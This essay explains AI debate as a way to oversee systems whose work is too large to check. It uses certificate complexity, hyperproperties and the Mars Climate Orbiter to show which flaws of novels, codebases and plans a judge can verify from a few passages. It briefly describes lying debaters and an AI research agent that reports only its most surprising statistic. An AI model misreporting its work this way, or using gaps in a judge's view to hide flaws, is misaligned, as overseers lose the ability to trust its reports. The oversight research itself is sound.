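# Which flaws of a whole artifact can be shown to a judge in a few passages, and what this means for AI debate

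## Flaws of a whole artifact and the debate game

Debate, introduced in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for a person to check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, who may see only part of the material, picks the winner. Some of the work that people would like to check this way is a single large object, such as a novel, a codebase or a plan, whose faults can lie in how the parts fit together. A judge who reads a few pages may be able to confirm some of these faults and not others.

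Suppose a critic makes two complaints about a 64-chapter novel. The first is that the heroine's father dies in chapter 3 but telephones her in chapter 41, and the second is that the book drags.

The critic can prove the complaint about the father by quoting the deathbed scene and the telephone call. Someone who has never opened the book can read the two passages and see the problem. The complaint about pacing doesn't seem provable this way. The critic can quote a slow page from chapter 20, but good novels have slow pages, and the author can answer that chapter 20 is a rest after the shipwreck in chapter 19. Quoting another slow page, from chapter 33, helps only a little. Whether a book drags depends on how much slow material it has and where that material falls, and it is hard to see how two quotations could establish that.

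### Witnesses

A few terms make the difference precise. An *artifact* is a large made thing that people judge as a whole. A *whole-artifact flaw* is a flaw that no single part shows when read alone. Both complaints about the novel are of this kind, since chapter 3 is a perfectly good death scene and chapter 41 a perfectly good telephone call. A *witness* is a set of parts, with a short explanation, from which a judge can see that a claim is true without reading the rest. (The word comes from complexity theory, where it helps to define the classes NP and coNP.)

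A *short witness* is a witness whose size stays fixed as the artifact grows. If the novel had 640 chapters instead of 64, the critic would still need only two of them to prove the flaw about the father, and the share of the book the judge has to read would fall from about 3% to about 0.3%. A *diffuse flaw* is a flaw whose every witness contains a large share of the artifact. If it takes half the chapters to prove that a book drags, the judge has to read 32 chapters of the shorter novel and 320 of the longer one. Some flaws fit neither definition. For example, a reader may have to combine intervals from seven chapters to see that a novel's dates are inconsistent, and a longer book might require a few more chapters, but far fewer than half.

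Diffuseness is hard to prove because the definition requires ruling out every small set of parts, including sets that nobody has thought to try. By contrast, one well-chosen pair of chapters is enough to show that a flaw has a short witness. So far, the example of the dragging book establishes only that no short witness is apparent.

Diffuse flaws can still be definite. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) lists unresolved storylines among the usual kinds of plot hole. Suppose a sealed letter arrives at the end of chapter 5 and nobody ever opens it. That is a fact about the book, not a matter of taste, but a judge would have to go through the next 59 chapters to confirm it.

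Ahuja and colleagues built a benchmark of continuity errors, which are more like the father's telephone call. They define a continuity error as a statement in a story whose negation follows from the rest of the story together with what readers ordinarily believe about the world, such as that dead men do not make telephone calls. Under this definition, the contradiction could rest on any number of other passages, but the test cases are narrower. An AI model took a fact from the first act of a short story and rewrote the later acts as if the fact were false, and human readers then confirmed that the result was inconsistent. To get full marks, a model under test has to identify a sentence that contains the error and a sentence that the error contradicts. This pair is a short witness, and the method of construction ensures that one exists. Scores on this benchmark therefore don't show how well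 a model finds contradictions that are spread more widely through a story.

In a codebase, the counterpart of the father's telephone call is a mismatch between two interfaces, such as when one module returns a distance in meters and another treats the number as feet. Each module is fine in isolation, but a few lines from each are enough to prove the fault. The counterpart of the dragging book is tangled architecture, where so many modules depend on one another that nobody can safely change any of them.

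*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes both kinds of trouble in a real project. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. Sumner, who works at the AI company Anthropic, used an Anthropic model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust, over 11 days. The change added more than a million lines. Other copies of the model reviewed the new code and were told to assume it was wrong. One of them caught a passage of about ten lines that passed a block of memory to a library and then freed it while the library was still using it. The whole witness is those lines and the fact that the library finishes closing things later, not at once.

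Circular dependencies gave Sumner more trouble. To split the program from a single unit into about 100, he needed one automated pass over the code to work out where the entangled pieces should go and another to move them. A single circular dependency can be shown in a few passages, which establish that module A needs module B and B needs A. But the tangle depends on how many such circles there are and how they interlock, so showing one circle doesn't prove that the program is tangled.

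Plans can go wrong in the same two ways. In a plan for a conference, the deposit on the hall may be due on March 1, while the committee that has to approve it meets on March 15. A critic can prove this clash by quoting two lines of the schedule. Or the plan may have no slack, because every task starts on the day the previous one ends, so a delay anywhere pushes back the opening. No two dates clash, and a critic who points to two tasks with no gap between them hasn't shown that the rest of the schedule has no gaps.

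### How a debate works

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues describe, two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under instructions such as favoring the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each debater for winning. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In experiments, researchers often assign the true answer to one debater and a false answer to the other instead, to see whether the honest side wins.

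"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This goes on until one debater has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply instead of listing everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali, and a debater who drops that line (to propose Hawaii, say) loses. A debate can therefore be short even when the full set of relevant arguments is enormous.

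A debate about the novel might start with Alice's claim that the plot is consistent. Bob quotes the father's death in chapter 3 and his telephone call in chapter 41. If the father faked his death, Alice quotes the chapter that reveals it, and the judge has read three passages from a book of 64 chapters. If he didn't, Alice has nothing to quote and Bob wins.

Irving and colleagues anticipated that the material behind a question, or the answer itself (they mention a 100-page report on quantitative easing), might be too large to show to a person, so they let the debaters reveal small parts of either. The revealed parts must be genuine, so a dishonest debater can choose a misleading passage but cannot forge one. The method also depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

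"AI safety via debate" reports a first experiment in which the judge sees only a small part of the whole. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters, one honest and one lying, each declared a digit in advance and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. These results are encouraging because which digit an image shows is a property of the whole image, and a few well-chosen pixels were usually enough to convey it. The pixels fell short of proof, though, since the liar still won about one time in nine with six pixels, most often by passing a digit off as an 8 or a 9. A digit is also a very simple object, which a handful of pixels comes close to determining, so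 the experiment gives little reason to expect that a few passages could convey the pacing of a novel.

Later experiments have used text and tested debate before a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from methods, also called debate, in which several AI models discuss a question and take a majority vote. In the experiments most like the case of the novel, the debaters have read a passage that the judge cannot see, and they present evidence from it. In this setting, debate can outperform consultancy, in which a single AI system argues its case to the judge without an opponent. The gains over consultancy have been smaller in mathematics, coding and logic.

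Results also vary with the judge. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

### Why its designers want it

Developers train AI systems in large part by rewarding good work, which requires someone who can tell which work is good. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI system that carries out a social science research project. The finished paper depends on many small choices, and some may be bad in ways that nobody thought to forbid, such as calculating hundreds of statistics for different subgroups, then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the full output directly,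 but a second AI system with a strong incentive to find the bad choice could point the expert to it.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that announced the original paper, describes the hope that debaters will do the searching for a judge, who can reason about a few arguments at a time but cannot search through all possible ones. The novel's 64 chapters form 2,016 pairs, and if Bob knows which pair to quote, the judge can ignore the other 2,015.

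Software companies already face a mild form of the problem. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output of code changes with AI and roughly succeeded after ten months. Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to handle, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. A larger survey of merged changes, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), also found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines, on code with and without signs of AI use. It isn't clear that lighter review did any damage at the company, because the rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat. But that rate mostly reflects faults that someone can trace to a particular change. If each of a thousand changes makes the architecture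 slightly more tangled, the rate might not be affected for a long time.

### Whether debate reaches only flaws with short witnesses

The judge's *reading budget* is how much of the artifact and of the debate the judge can inspect. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the number of bits the judge looks at, in both the original material and what the debaters have written. The father's telephone call fits into almost any reading budget. If the slow pacing is diffuse, its witness does not fit into a budget much smaller than the book. Does debate therefore work only for flaws that have short witnesses?

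*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes a minimal debate game in which the debaters can only reveal true facts, N each, to a judge who updates correctly on every one. If the right answer depends on N facts or fewer, honesty wins because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With N + 1 relevant facts, honesty is no longer guaranteed to win. The error in the judge's answer can then be as large as possible in the worst case, and for some questions it averages half the maximum.

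For example, suppose each debater may show the judge four chapters, and the question is whether chapters 10 to 14 all take place in winter, which they do. The honest debater can show only four of the five, and the opponent won't show the last one, so the judge has to guess. For a claim that depends on all 64 chapters in this way, the honest debater would have to show all 64.

The debaters in this game, however, can say very little. They cannot claim that almost nothing happens between chapters 20 and 45 and then defend that claim when it is attacked. Kovařík and Carey suggest that such high-level claims may be critical to the success of debate, because they commit the debater who makes them. For example, if Alice says that a brown patch in a hidden photograph is a dog's ear, Bob may be able to refute her by revealing one white pixel.

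There are three views of how far debate can reach once debaters can make claims about large stretches of an artifact. The first is that the flaws that matter can be pointed to, so if a book drags, a good enough critic will find a few passages that show it. The second is that some serious flaws can't be located in any small set of parts, so a judge who reads only a few passages will miss them however well the debaters argue. The third is that further rounds of debate can substitute for such passages. One debater commits to a detailed account of the whole artifact, the other points to a false step in that account, and the judge checks only that step. In theory, this procedure extends debate to every question in a very large class called PSPACE.

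## How NP and coNP apply to showing a flaw

Two quotations can prove that a novel contradicts itself, but it isn't obvious which quotations could prove that it doesn't. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work it takes to answer different questions, calls the first kind of claim NP and the second coNP.

A yes-or-no question is in the class P if a computer can answer it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. It is in NP if every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. With q for the question, x for a possible witness and H for a quick check, the definitions look like this:

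- P: the answer is yes exactly when H(q) holds.
- NP: the answer is yes exactly when H(q, x) holds for some x, written ∃x H(q, x).
- coNP: the answer is yes exactly when H(q, x) holds for every x, written ∀x H(q, x). A single x that fails the check is then a witness for "no".

Irving and colleagues use these classes as an analogy, with a human judge in place of H. A judge who answers without help corresponds to P, and a judge who checks a witness that an AI system has found corresponds to NP.

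The standard example of an NP question is satisfiability, which asks whether some setting of a list of true-or-false variables meets a list of conditions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI system can prove to a person that the answer is yes by showing a setting that works. Nobody knows a similarly short kind of proof for every case where the answer is no. Checking every setting is impractical, since 64 variables have about 18 quintillion of them. Whether a short proof always exists when the answer is no is the unsolved question of whether NP equals coNP.

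The complaint about the heroine's father has the form of an NP question because it claims that some pair of chapters conflicts, while the reply that the book is consistent has the form of coNP because it claims that every pair is free of conflict. The critic's case is easier to present, since the judge only has to read the two chapters the critic names, 3 and 41. A defender who quotes chapters 3 and 4 to show that they agree rules out a conflict in only one of 2,016 pairs. The defender does better to challenge the critic to name a conflicting pair. If a critic who has read the whole book can't, that is some evidence that the book is consistent, but its strength depends on how good the critic is at finding contradictions.

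### Trying every pair

A program can check a 64-chapter novel for conflicts between chapters by comparing all 2,016 pairs. If it reaches the end without finding a conflict, it has established that no pair conflicts. Showing consistency this way avoids the difficulty of showing that no setting of the variables works. A novel of 640 chapters has 204,480 pairs, so a book ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

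The same method works for any witness of fixed size. If a flaw always shows in some set of k parts, an artifact with n parts has at most n^k sets to try, which is polynomial in n for fixed k. If each set can be checked in polynomial time, the claim that such a flaw exists and its denial are both in P, and a polynomial-time judge needs no witness for either. Satisfiability is different because its witness grows with the input, and each additional variable doubles the number of settings to try.

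A polynomial-time search can still be impractical. If showing a flaw required 10 chapters out of 64, finding it by trying every set would mean checking about 151 billion sets. Even comparing every pair of chapters would take a person 672 hours, at 20 minutes for each of the 2,016 pairs.

More importantly, the definitions of P and NP assume that the judge can read the whole input. Reading a book from beginning to end takes a number of steps proportional to its length, which is well within polynomial time. But in a debate about a large artifact, the judge can't read the whole thing. There is still an asymmetry between the critic and the defender, but it is in how much the judge has to read. The critic needs the judge to read two chapters, while a proof of consistency seems to require reading all 64.

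### How many parts a proof needs

To count this, complexity theorists treat the artifact as a list of n parts and the question as a function that gives a yes or a no for every way of filling in those parts. *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2002) defines a certificate as an assignment of contents to some of the parts that fixes the answer, whatever the other parts contain. The certificate complexity for "yes", written C₁, is the number of parts in the smallest certificate for a "yes" artifact, in the worst case. C₀ is the same number for "no". In the theory of debate, Li and colleagues also represent a yes-or-no question as a function of this kind, and they count how many times a protocol has to consult human judgment.

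A certificate has to meet a stricter standard than a witness that merely convinces a judge, since it must leave no way of filling in the rest that would change the answer. To work out some cases, suppose that any chapter could contain anything, and that whether two chapters conflict depends only on those two, so no third chapter can explain the conflict away. These are the numbers for the novel of 64 chapters:

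| Claim | Chapters needed to prove it (C₁) | Chapters needed to refute it (C₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Some chapter is bad | 1 | 64 |
| Some pair of chapters conflicts | 2 | 64 |
| Most chapters are slow | 33 | 32 |
| A ring changes hands an odd number of times | 64 | 64 |

One bad chapter proves that there is a bad chapter. To prove that there isn't one, the defender has to show all 64, because any chapter left out could be the bad one. Reading in a clever order doesn't help either. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Decision Trees*, show this by imagining an adversary who decides what each part contains only when the reader asks for it. If the adversary supplies a good chapter 63 times in a row, the reader still doesn't know the answer. The argument for conflicting pairs is the same, since the last chapter could conflict with one of the others. (The defender has to show 64 chapters, not 2,016, because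 the 64 chapters contain all the pairs.)

For the claim that most chapters are slow, the critic and the defender need almost the same amount of evidence. The critic has to show 33 slow chapters, and the defender has to show 32 that aren't slow, because the remaining 32 can't be a majority. Neither side can prove its case with a few chapters.

Suppose that two sisters in a 64-chapter novel pass a ring back and forth, at most once in each chapter. The elder sister has it at the start, and the narrator doesn't say who has it again until the end. The younger sister should end up with the ring only if the number of handovers is odd. Mathematicians call whether a number is odd or even its parity. A reader who has read 63 of the 64 chapters can't tell who should have the ring. If the wrong sister wears it at the end, the novel has a definite flaw, but proving it requires the entire book.

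Parity also illustrates a general way to show that small certificates don't exist. Cai and Langley (2020), in *Boolean Function Complexity Measures*, prove that if changing one part alone would change the answer, every certificate must include that part. With the ring, this is true of all 64 chapters in every possible book. In a book with exactly 33 slow chapters, it is true of each slow chapter, because speeding up any one of them would remove the majority. So one can prove that a flaw is diffuse without checking every small set of chapters. But the proof requires an exact definition of the flaw, and nobody has given one for a book that drags.

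The size of a witness depends on what counts as a part. Arora and Barak work out certificates for whether a network is connected, a question that also arises in software. Suppose a codebase has 64 modules, and each of the 2,016 possible links between two modules counts as a part, whether or not the link exists. A developer wants to divide the modules into two groups with no links between them, which is impossible if the network is connected. A critic needs 63 links, enough to join all the modules, to prove that it is connected. A defender may have to show that as many as 1,024 links are absent to prove that it isn't, because two groups of 32 modules have that many possible links between them. A reader working alone may have to check all 2,016. The critic's 63 links are only about 3% of the possible links, but they involve every module, so the witness looks small only if the judge counts links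 rather than modules.

Reading chapters at random is a poor substitute for a critic when the flaw is in one place. A bound from Buhrman and de Wolf implies that a reader who picks chapters at random needs at least 22 of the 64 to tell whether any is bad, even if the reader only has to be right two-thirds of the time. If the book has a single conflicting pair, a random half of the book includes both chapters only about one time in four. (A related number, fractional block sensitivity, measures how easily a few false sub-claims can overturn a conclusion without random checks catching them. Dafni, Filmus and colleagues (2020) show in *Complexity Measures on the Symmetric Group and Beyond* that it is never larger than certificate complexity.) Widespread flaws can be easier to find by sampling. If 48 of the 64 chapters are slow, more than half of a random ten will be slow more than nine times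 out of ten, which is good evidence of the flaw, though not a certificate.

Certificate complexity also applies only to proofs that a judge can check without hearing a reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that when two debaters argue about a question like the one about the ring, the amount the judge has to inspect can grow in proportion to log n instead of n.

### When both sides have short proofs

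In each case in the table, at least one side needs a large share of the book. This is expected, because if every flawed novel and every sound novel had a short certificate, a judge could work out alone which kind a novel was by reading a small number of chapters.

A lone reader never has to inspect more than C₀ × C₁ parts. Researchers usually state this bound for parts that can take only two values, 0 and 1, but Dafni and colleagues prove a version for parts, such as chapters, that can take any number of values.

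The proof starts from the fact that a certificate for a flaw and a certificate for soundness always require different contents for at least one chapter they have in common. Otherwise a book could contain both certificates and be both flawed and sound.

Now suppose a reader has the novel and no one to help. The reader thinks of a possible flaw, meaning contents for at most C₁ chapters that would prove the book flawed. These contents must be consistent with everything read so far. The reader then reads those chapters. If they have the contents in question, the book is flawed and the search is over. If not, the reader repeats the process with another possible flaw, one that is consistent with what those chapters turned out to contain as well as everything read before.

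If the book is sound, it has a certificate of soundness with at most C₀ chapters, although the reader doesn't know which ones they are. Each possible flaw the reader tests must disagree with this certificate about some chapter. The reader can't have read that chapter already, because the possible flaw was consistent with all the chapters read so far. So in each round the reader reads at least one new chapter of the certificate, and after at most C₀ rounds the reader has read all of it and knows that the book is sound. If the reader has not found a proof of soundness after C₀ rounds, the book must be flawed. Each round takes at most C₁ chapters, so the reader reads at most C₀ × C₁ chapters in total.

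For example, if three chapters were always enough to prove a novel flawed and three were always enough to prove it sound, a judge could decide alone by reading nine chapters, whether the book had 64 chapters or 640. Debaters would save the judge at most six chapters of reading. They might still save the judge a lot of thought, since the theorem covers only the number of chapters read, not the effort of working out which possible flaw to test next.

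The result also means that a defender, however ingenious, can't always prove consistency by quoting a few chapters. A lone reader may need all 64 chapters to find out whether any two conflict, while two chapters are enough to prove a conflict. Since C₀ × 2 has to be at least 64, a certificate of consistency must sometimes contain at least 32 chapters. (As the table shows, the true number is 64.)

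Between these extremes, debaters can help on both sides. Suppose a novel has 8 parts of 8 chapters each, and the publisher wants the heroine to narrate at least one chapter in every part. The author can prove the book complies by showing one such chapter from each part, 8 in all. A critic can prove it doesn't by showing all 8 chapters of a part she never narrates. A reader working alone may have to look at all 64 chapters. Buhrman and de Wolf use a function of this kind, and since 8 × 8 = 64, the example shows that the product bound can be exact. The bound also implies that when a lone reader would need all n pieces of an artifact, at least one side needs a certificate of √n pieces or more, which is still far fewer than n for a long book.

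Arora and Barak draw a rough correspondence between the two theories. A question that a lone reader can answer by reading little corresponds to P, one with short certificates for "yes" corresponds to NP, and one with short certificates for "no" corresponds to coNP. They add that the analogy may not be exact, because P equals the overlap of NP and coNP in the certificate setting, but nobody knows whether it does in ordinary computation.

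The bound also depends on the assumption that any chapter could contain anything. Dafni and colleagues give a simple case where the bound fails. In terms of the novel, suppose the judge knows that exactly one of the 64 chapters contains a murder, and wants to know whether it happens in the first half. Whichever answer is right, one chapter proves it. But a lone reader may have to go through 32 chapters, more than the one that the product bound allows. Similar knowledge is common with real artifacts. If a judge knows that exactly one function in a codebase writes to the database, a debater can settle whether that function checks its input by showing it, but a judge alone might have to read most of the code to find it. So the conclusion that a judge could manage without debaters holds when the judge knows nothing about the artifact beforehand, but it is weaker for real novels and codebases.

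### When the defender holds the witness

The critic sometimes has the harder case. To prove that nobody ever opens the sealed letter from chapter 5, the critic would have to show the judge all 59 later chapters. If the complaint is wrong, the defender can refute it by showing the one chapter in which somebody opens the letter. Complaints about omissions tend to have this form, for example that a program never deletes its temporary files or that a plan doesn't allow for bad weather.

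A debate can handle both forms by requiring a witness from whichever side claims that something exists. The critic has to produce the two chapters that conflict, and the defender has to produce the chapter where somebody opens the letter. If that side produces no witness, the judge decides for the other side, having read very little. This works well when a side with a true claim can reliably find its witness. That seems a safe assumption for the letter, because a debater who has read the book only has to search 59 chapters.

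A flaw in a plan may be hard to show in a few passages. Suppose a conference plan has 20 talks to put in order, and lists which speakers arrive late, which have to leave early, and which talks must come before others. A critic objects that no schedule satisfies the plan. This is a universal claim, so the defender can refute it by producing one schedule that works, which the judge can check against the list. To prove the claim, the critic has to rule out about 2.4 quintillion possible orders.

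Sometimes the critic can show the judge in a few lines that a plan is impossible, for example when three speakers are available only on Monday morning and Monday morning has only two slots. But an impossible plan may not contain a small clash like this. Scheduling problems of this kind are, in general, among the hardest in NP, so if every impossible plan had a short proof that a judge could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

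The judge can't try every possibility here, as it could with pairs of chapters, because the witness is a complete schedule, which grows with the plan. Certificate complexity doesn't capture this difficulty because it measures only how much the judge must read. The plan might fit on two pages, and those pages settle whether a schedule exists, so they are a certificate in the technical sense. But a judge who has read every line may still have no idea of the answer, and a larger reading budget would not help, because what the judge lacks is time to search.

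A debater can also run out of time. Lechner and colleagues argue that even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP. They think that AI systems that seem to solve such problems have probably learned something about the cases that come up in practice. If so, a defender that does well with ordinary conference plans could still fail to find an existing schedule for an unusually awkward one. The judge would then accept the critic's false claim that the plan is impossible. When neither side can produce a witness, the judge should base its belief on how likely a defender of that ability would be to find a schedule if there were one.

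A much larger plan can involve both kinds of difficulty. Suppose the defender produces a schedule for a construction project with 5,000 requirements. The judge has the witness but can't check it against all of them. The critic can point to a requirement that the schedule breaks, if there is one, and the judge then reads that requirement and the relevant lines of the schedule. The defender's claim now has the form "there is a schedule such that, for every requirement, the schedule meets it", or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which Irving and colleagues match to a debate in which each side makes one move. A computer could check all 5,000 requirements without help, so the question is still in NP, but the critic's move spares a human judge nearly all the reading.

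## The view that serious flaws can be shown in a few passages

A critic can show that a construction schedule fails by quoting one requirement it breaks, even if the schedule has to meet 5,000. The same may be true of many flaws in novels and codebases, because much of what people want from a large artifact amounts to a long list of requirements that each concern only a few parts. For example, no character should act after dying, and no module should read a file that another module has already deleted. To prove that the artifact fails, a critic needs only one broken requirement and the few parts that break it.

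Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, come close to the view that a critic can show most of the flaws that matter by pointing to them. They worked at OpenAI on models that help human evaluators find flaws in AI-written answers, and they hoped that a model could give a concrete criticism of any flawed answer. They reasoned that checking a criticism is usually easier than coming up with it, as when a programmer confirms a bug that someone else has found. They list the assumption that a critic can put every flaw into words among the limitations of their approach.

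### What makes a witness short

A flaw has a short witness, meaning a few passages that prove it, when the requirement it violates forbids some combination of a fixed number of parts. Suppose a publisher allows at most two chapters of a novel to open with a dream. Three chapters that open with dreams prove a violation, whether the book has 64 chapters or 640. If the publisher instead allows at most a quarter of the chapters to open with a dream, a critic must show 17 such chapters from the shorter book or 161 from the longer one.

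Formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that programs meet their specifications, has a precise version of this idea. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system by the set of all its possible runs, where each run is a sequence of states. A safety property is a requirement that some bad thing not happen in any run. An observer must be able to detect the bad thing in finite time, and nothing later in the run can undo it. For example, a security policy may forbid a program from writing to the network after reading a file. One run, cut off just after the forbidden write, proves that the program violates the policy.

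Other requirements concern several runs at once. Suppose a system must behave predictably to a user who can't see its secrets. Showing a violation takes two runs that look the same to the user at the start and different later on. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement *k-safety* if any violation shows up in at most k runs, each cut off at some finite point, no matter what other runs the system has. The policy about files and the network is 1-safety, and the requirement of predictable behavior is 2-safety. The framework is still in use, and *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) reviews a decade of work on logics for requirements that relate several runs, including those about information flow and robustness.

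Clarkson and Schneider prove that, for a fixed k, checking a k-safety requirement for one system amounts to checking an ordinary safety property for k copies of it running side by side. With two copies, a checking tool treats each pair of runs as a single run and looks for where the two diverge. A judge who compares chapter 3 with chapter 41 does something similar.

The proof of a violation can be finite and still need many runs. Suppose a system splits a password into k pieces, an attacker needs all of them, and each run may reveal one. The requirement that the system never reveal all the pieces is k-safety, meaning that at most k runs are needed to prove a violation. With 64 pieces, the proof may need 64 runs. If the requirement covers every possible number of pieces, it isn't k-safety for any fixed k, although some finite number of runs always proves a violation.

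Flaws in average response time are harder for a critic to show. Clarkson and Schneider classify the requirement that the mean response time over all runs be at most one second as *hyperliveness*, which means that any finite set of observations is compatible with some system that meets it. However many slow runs a critic collects, the system might have enough quick responses in other runs to bring the mean down to one second. By contrast, a cap on each response time is a safety property. Wayne, in *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties*, makes the same point with a cap of 10 milliseconds, where a single slower run is enough to show a violation.

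One response is to replace averages with caps wherever possible, since a critic can show that a cap was broken by pointing to one case. But a system can meet a cap and still have too high an average. If it takes two seconds over every response, it meets a five-second cap but fails a requirement that responses average under one second.

The argument about response times also assumes that the number of further runs is unlimited, but a finished novel or a closed log can't grow. If a log contains 64 responses, one that took more than 64 seconds is enough to prove that the mean was above one second. If every response took two seconds, the critic has to show 33 of them. So a bad average in a finished artifact can have a short witness when the trouble is concentrated in a few places, but not when it is spread evenly.

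### The Mars Climate Orbiter

In September 1999, NASA lost a weather satellite, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because two programs used different units for the same quantity. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces how the error led to the loss. The spacecraft steadied itself with flywheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to keep them from spinning too fast. After each firing, a ground program called SM_FORCES calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which the navigation software used to estimate where the spacecraft was going.

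The specification for the file required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-force seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons. If a firing delivered 10 pound-force seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds, the file listed 10, and the navigation software read it as 10 newton-seconds. The software therefore underestimated every firing by a factor of about 4.45. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, and small errors built up over the nine-month flight. The navigators had aimed for a first pass 226 kilometers above Mars. When they redid the calculation with the right units, they got 57 kilometers, which was below the 80 kilometers they thought was the lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive.

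A critic who shows a judge only the line that writes pounds and the line that reads newtons has given good grounds for suspicion, but not a proof, because some other piece of code might convert the number on the way. A complete witness contains four things:

- the producer, which is the code in SM_FORCES that reports the impulse in pound-force seconds;
- the consumer, which is the navigation code that treats the number as newton-seconds;
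- the path between them, which is the file, along with evidence that the navigation software really takes its numbers from it;
- the absence of a conversion anywhere on that path.

The evidence that the path was in use matters. For the first four months of the flight, format errors kept the navigation team from using the files at all, so the mismatch existed but did not harm the team's estimates.

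A claim that a conversion is missing covers all the code the number passes through, so the witness gets longer as that path does. Here the path was a single file. If a number passes through a dozen modules, the critic has to show the relevant code in all of them or challenge the defender to point to a conversion. The witness stays short only if such paths don't get longer as the codebase grows. The critic can prove that the programs disagree without the written specification, but the specification shows which of them was wrong.

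A critic could also have shown that something was wrong without reading any code, by comparing the spacecraft's figure for one firing with the figure from the ground. The spacecraft's software did the same calculation correctly in metric units and sent the resulting changes in velocity to Earth, so the two figures would have differed by a factor of about 4.45. NASA reports that an early comparison of the spacecraft's data with the tracking data might have exposed the problem, but the navigation team didn't know until long after launch that the spacecraft was sending this data.

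Nobody found the witness in time. The navigators started using the files in April 1999 and saw within about a week that something was off. They could measure velocity directly only along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust was perpendicular to that line. They relied on e-mail instead of the formal system for reporting problems, and engineers identified the mismatch six days after the loss. NASA (2009) later put much of the blame on verification and validation, which did not confirm that the navigation software met its requirements. In *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, published by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, JPL director Edward Stone called the mistake a "simple error". The case is good evidence that a catastrophic flaw can have a short witness, but no evidence that a critic will find it.

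NASA's definition of a root cause may also make the example look neater than it was. The investigation board defined it as the first act or omission in the chain of events that someone could have controlled systematically. An inquiry that uses this definition will tend to end with something a critic can point to. The board also listed eight contributing causes. One was that the navigation team had too few people, which a staff list would show. Another was poor communication among the teams, a pattern that spans many conversations and includes times when the teams didn't talk at all.

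### Failures that seem to involve every part

Some inconsistencies that appear to involve a whole artifact can be proved with only two of its parts. Suppose each chapter of a 64-chapter novel contains a clue about the date of a wedding, and each clue leaves an unbroken range of possible dates. A reader who has taken notes on all the chapters finds that no date fits every clue. Because each range is unbroken, at least two of the clues must contradict each other, and the reader can prove the inconsistency by showing only those two.

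To find the pair, the reader takes the range that starts latest and the range that ends earliest. If the first starts after the second has ended, the ranges share no date, and their two chapters are the witness. If it doesn't, the latest starting date falls inside every range and so fits every clue. The same argument applies to any set of time windows, such as the hours when each of 64 people can attend a meeting. If no moment falls inside all the windows, at least two of them don't overlap.

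This is the simplest case of Helly's theorem, which Eduard Helly stated in 1913. Amenta, De Loera and Soberón (2015) give the general version in *Helly's Theorem*. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If a finite collection of convex sets in d-dimensional space has no point common to all of them, then some d + 1 or fewer of the sets already have no point in common. For a plan, each dimension is a quantity to be decided, and each convex set contains the choices that one requirement allows. So if no choice satisfies all the requirements, the critic never needs to quote more than d + 1 of them, even if there are thousands.

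For example, suppose a conference plan has to fix the number of hours for talks and for breaks. One line requires at least 5 hours of talks, another requires at least 2 hours of breaks, and a third limits the total to the 6 hours the hall is available. Any two of these lines are compatible, but the three together are not. There are two quantities, so d is 2 and the witness has three lines, the most the theorem allows. The explanation is that the first two lines add up to at least 7 hours, and the third allows only 6. *Helly systems and certificates in optimization* (Basu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the general form of this explanation, called a Farkas certificate. It gives the number to multiply each requirement by so that adding them up produces a contradiction.

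Helly's theorem also applies to the dates in a novel, where a reader may need seven chapters to find an inconsistency. Suppose one chapter puts the first of seven events at least a day before the second, another puts the second at least a day before the third, and so on, until a seventh chapter puts the seventh event at least a day before the first. These seven statements are inconsistent, but any six of them are consistent. If the reader counts days from the first event, there are six unknown dates, so by Helly's theorem seven statements are always enough to show an inconsistency, even in a much longer novel that dates the same seven events.

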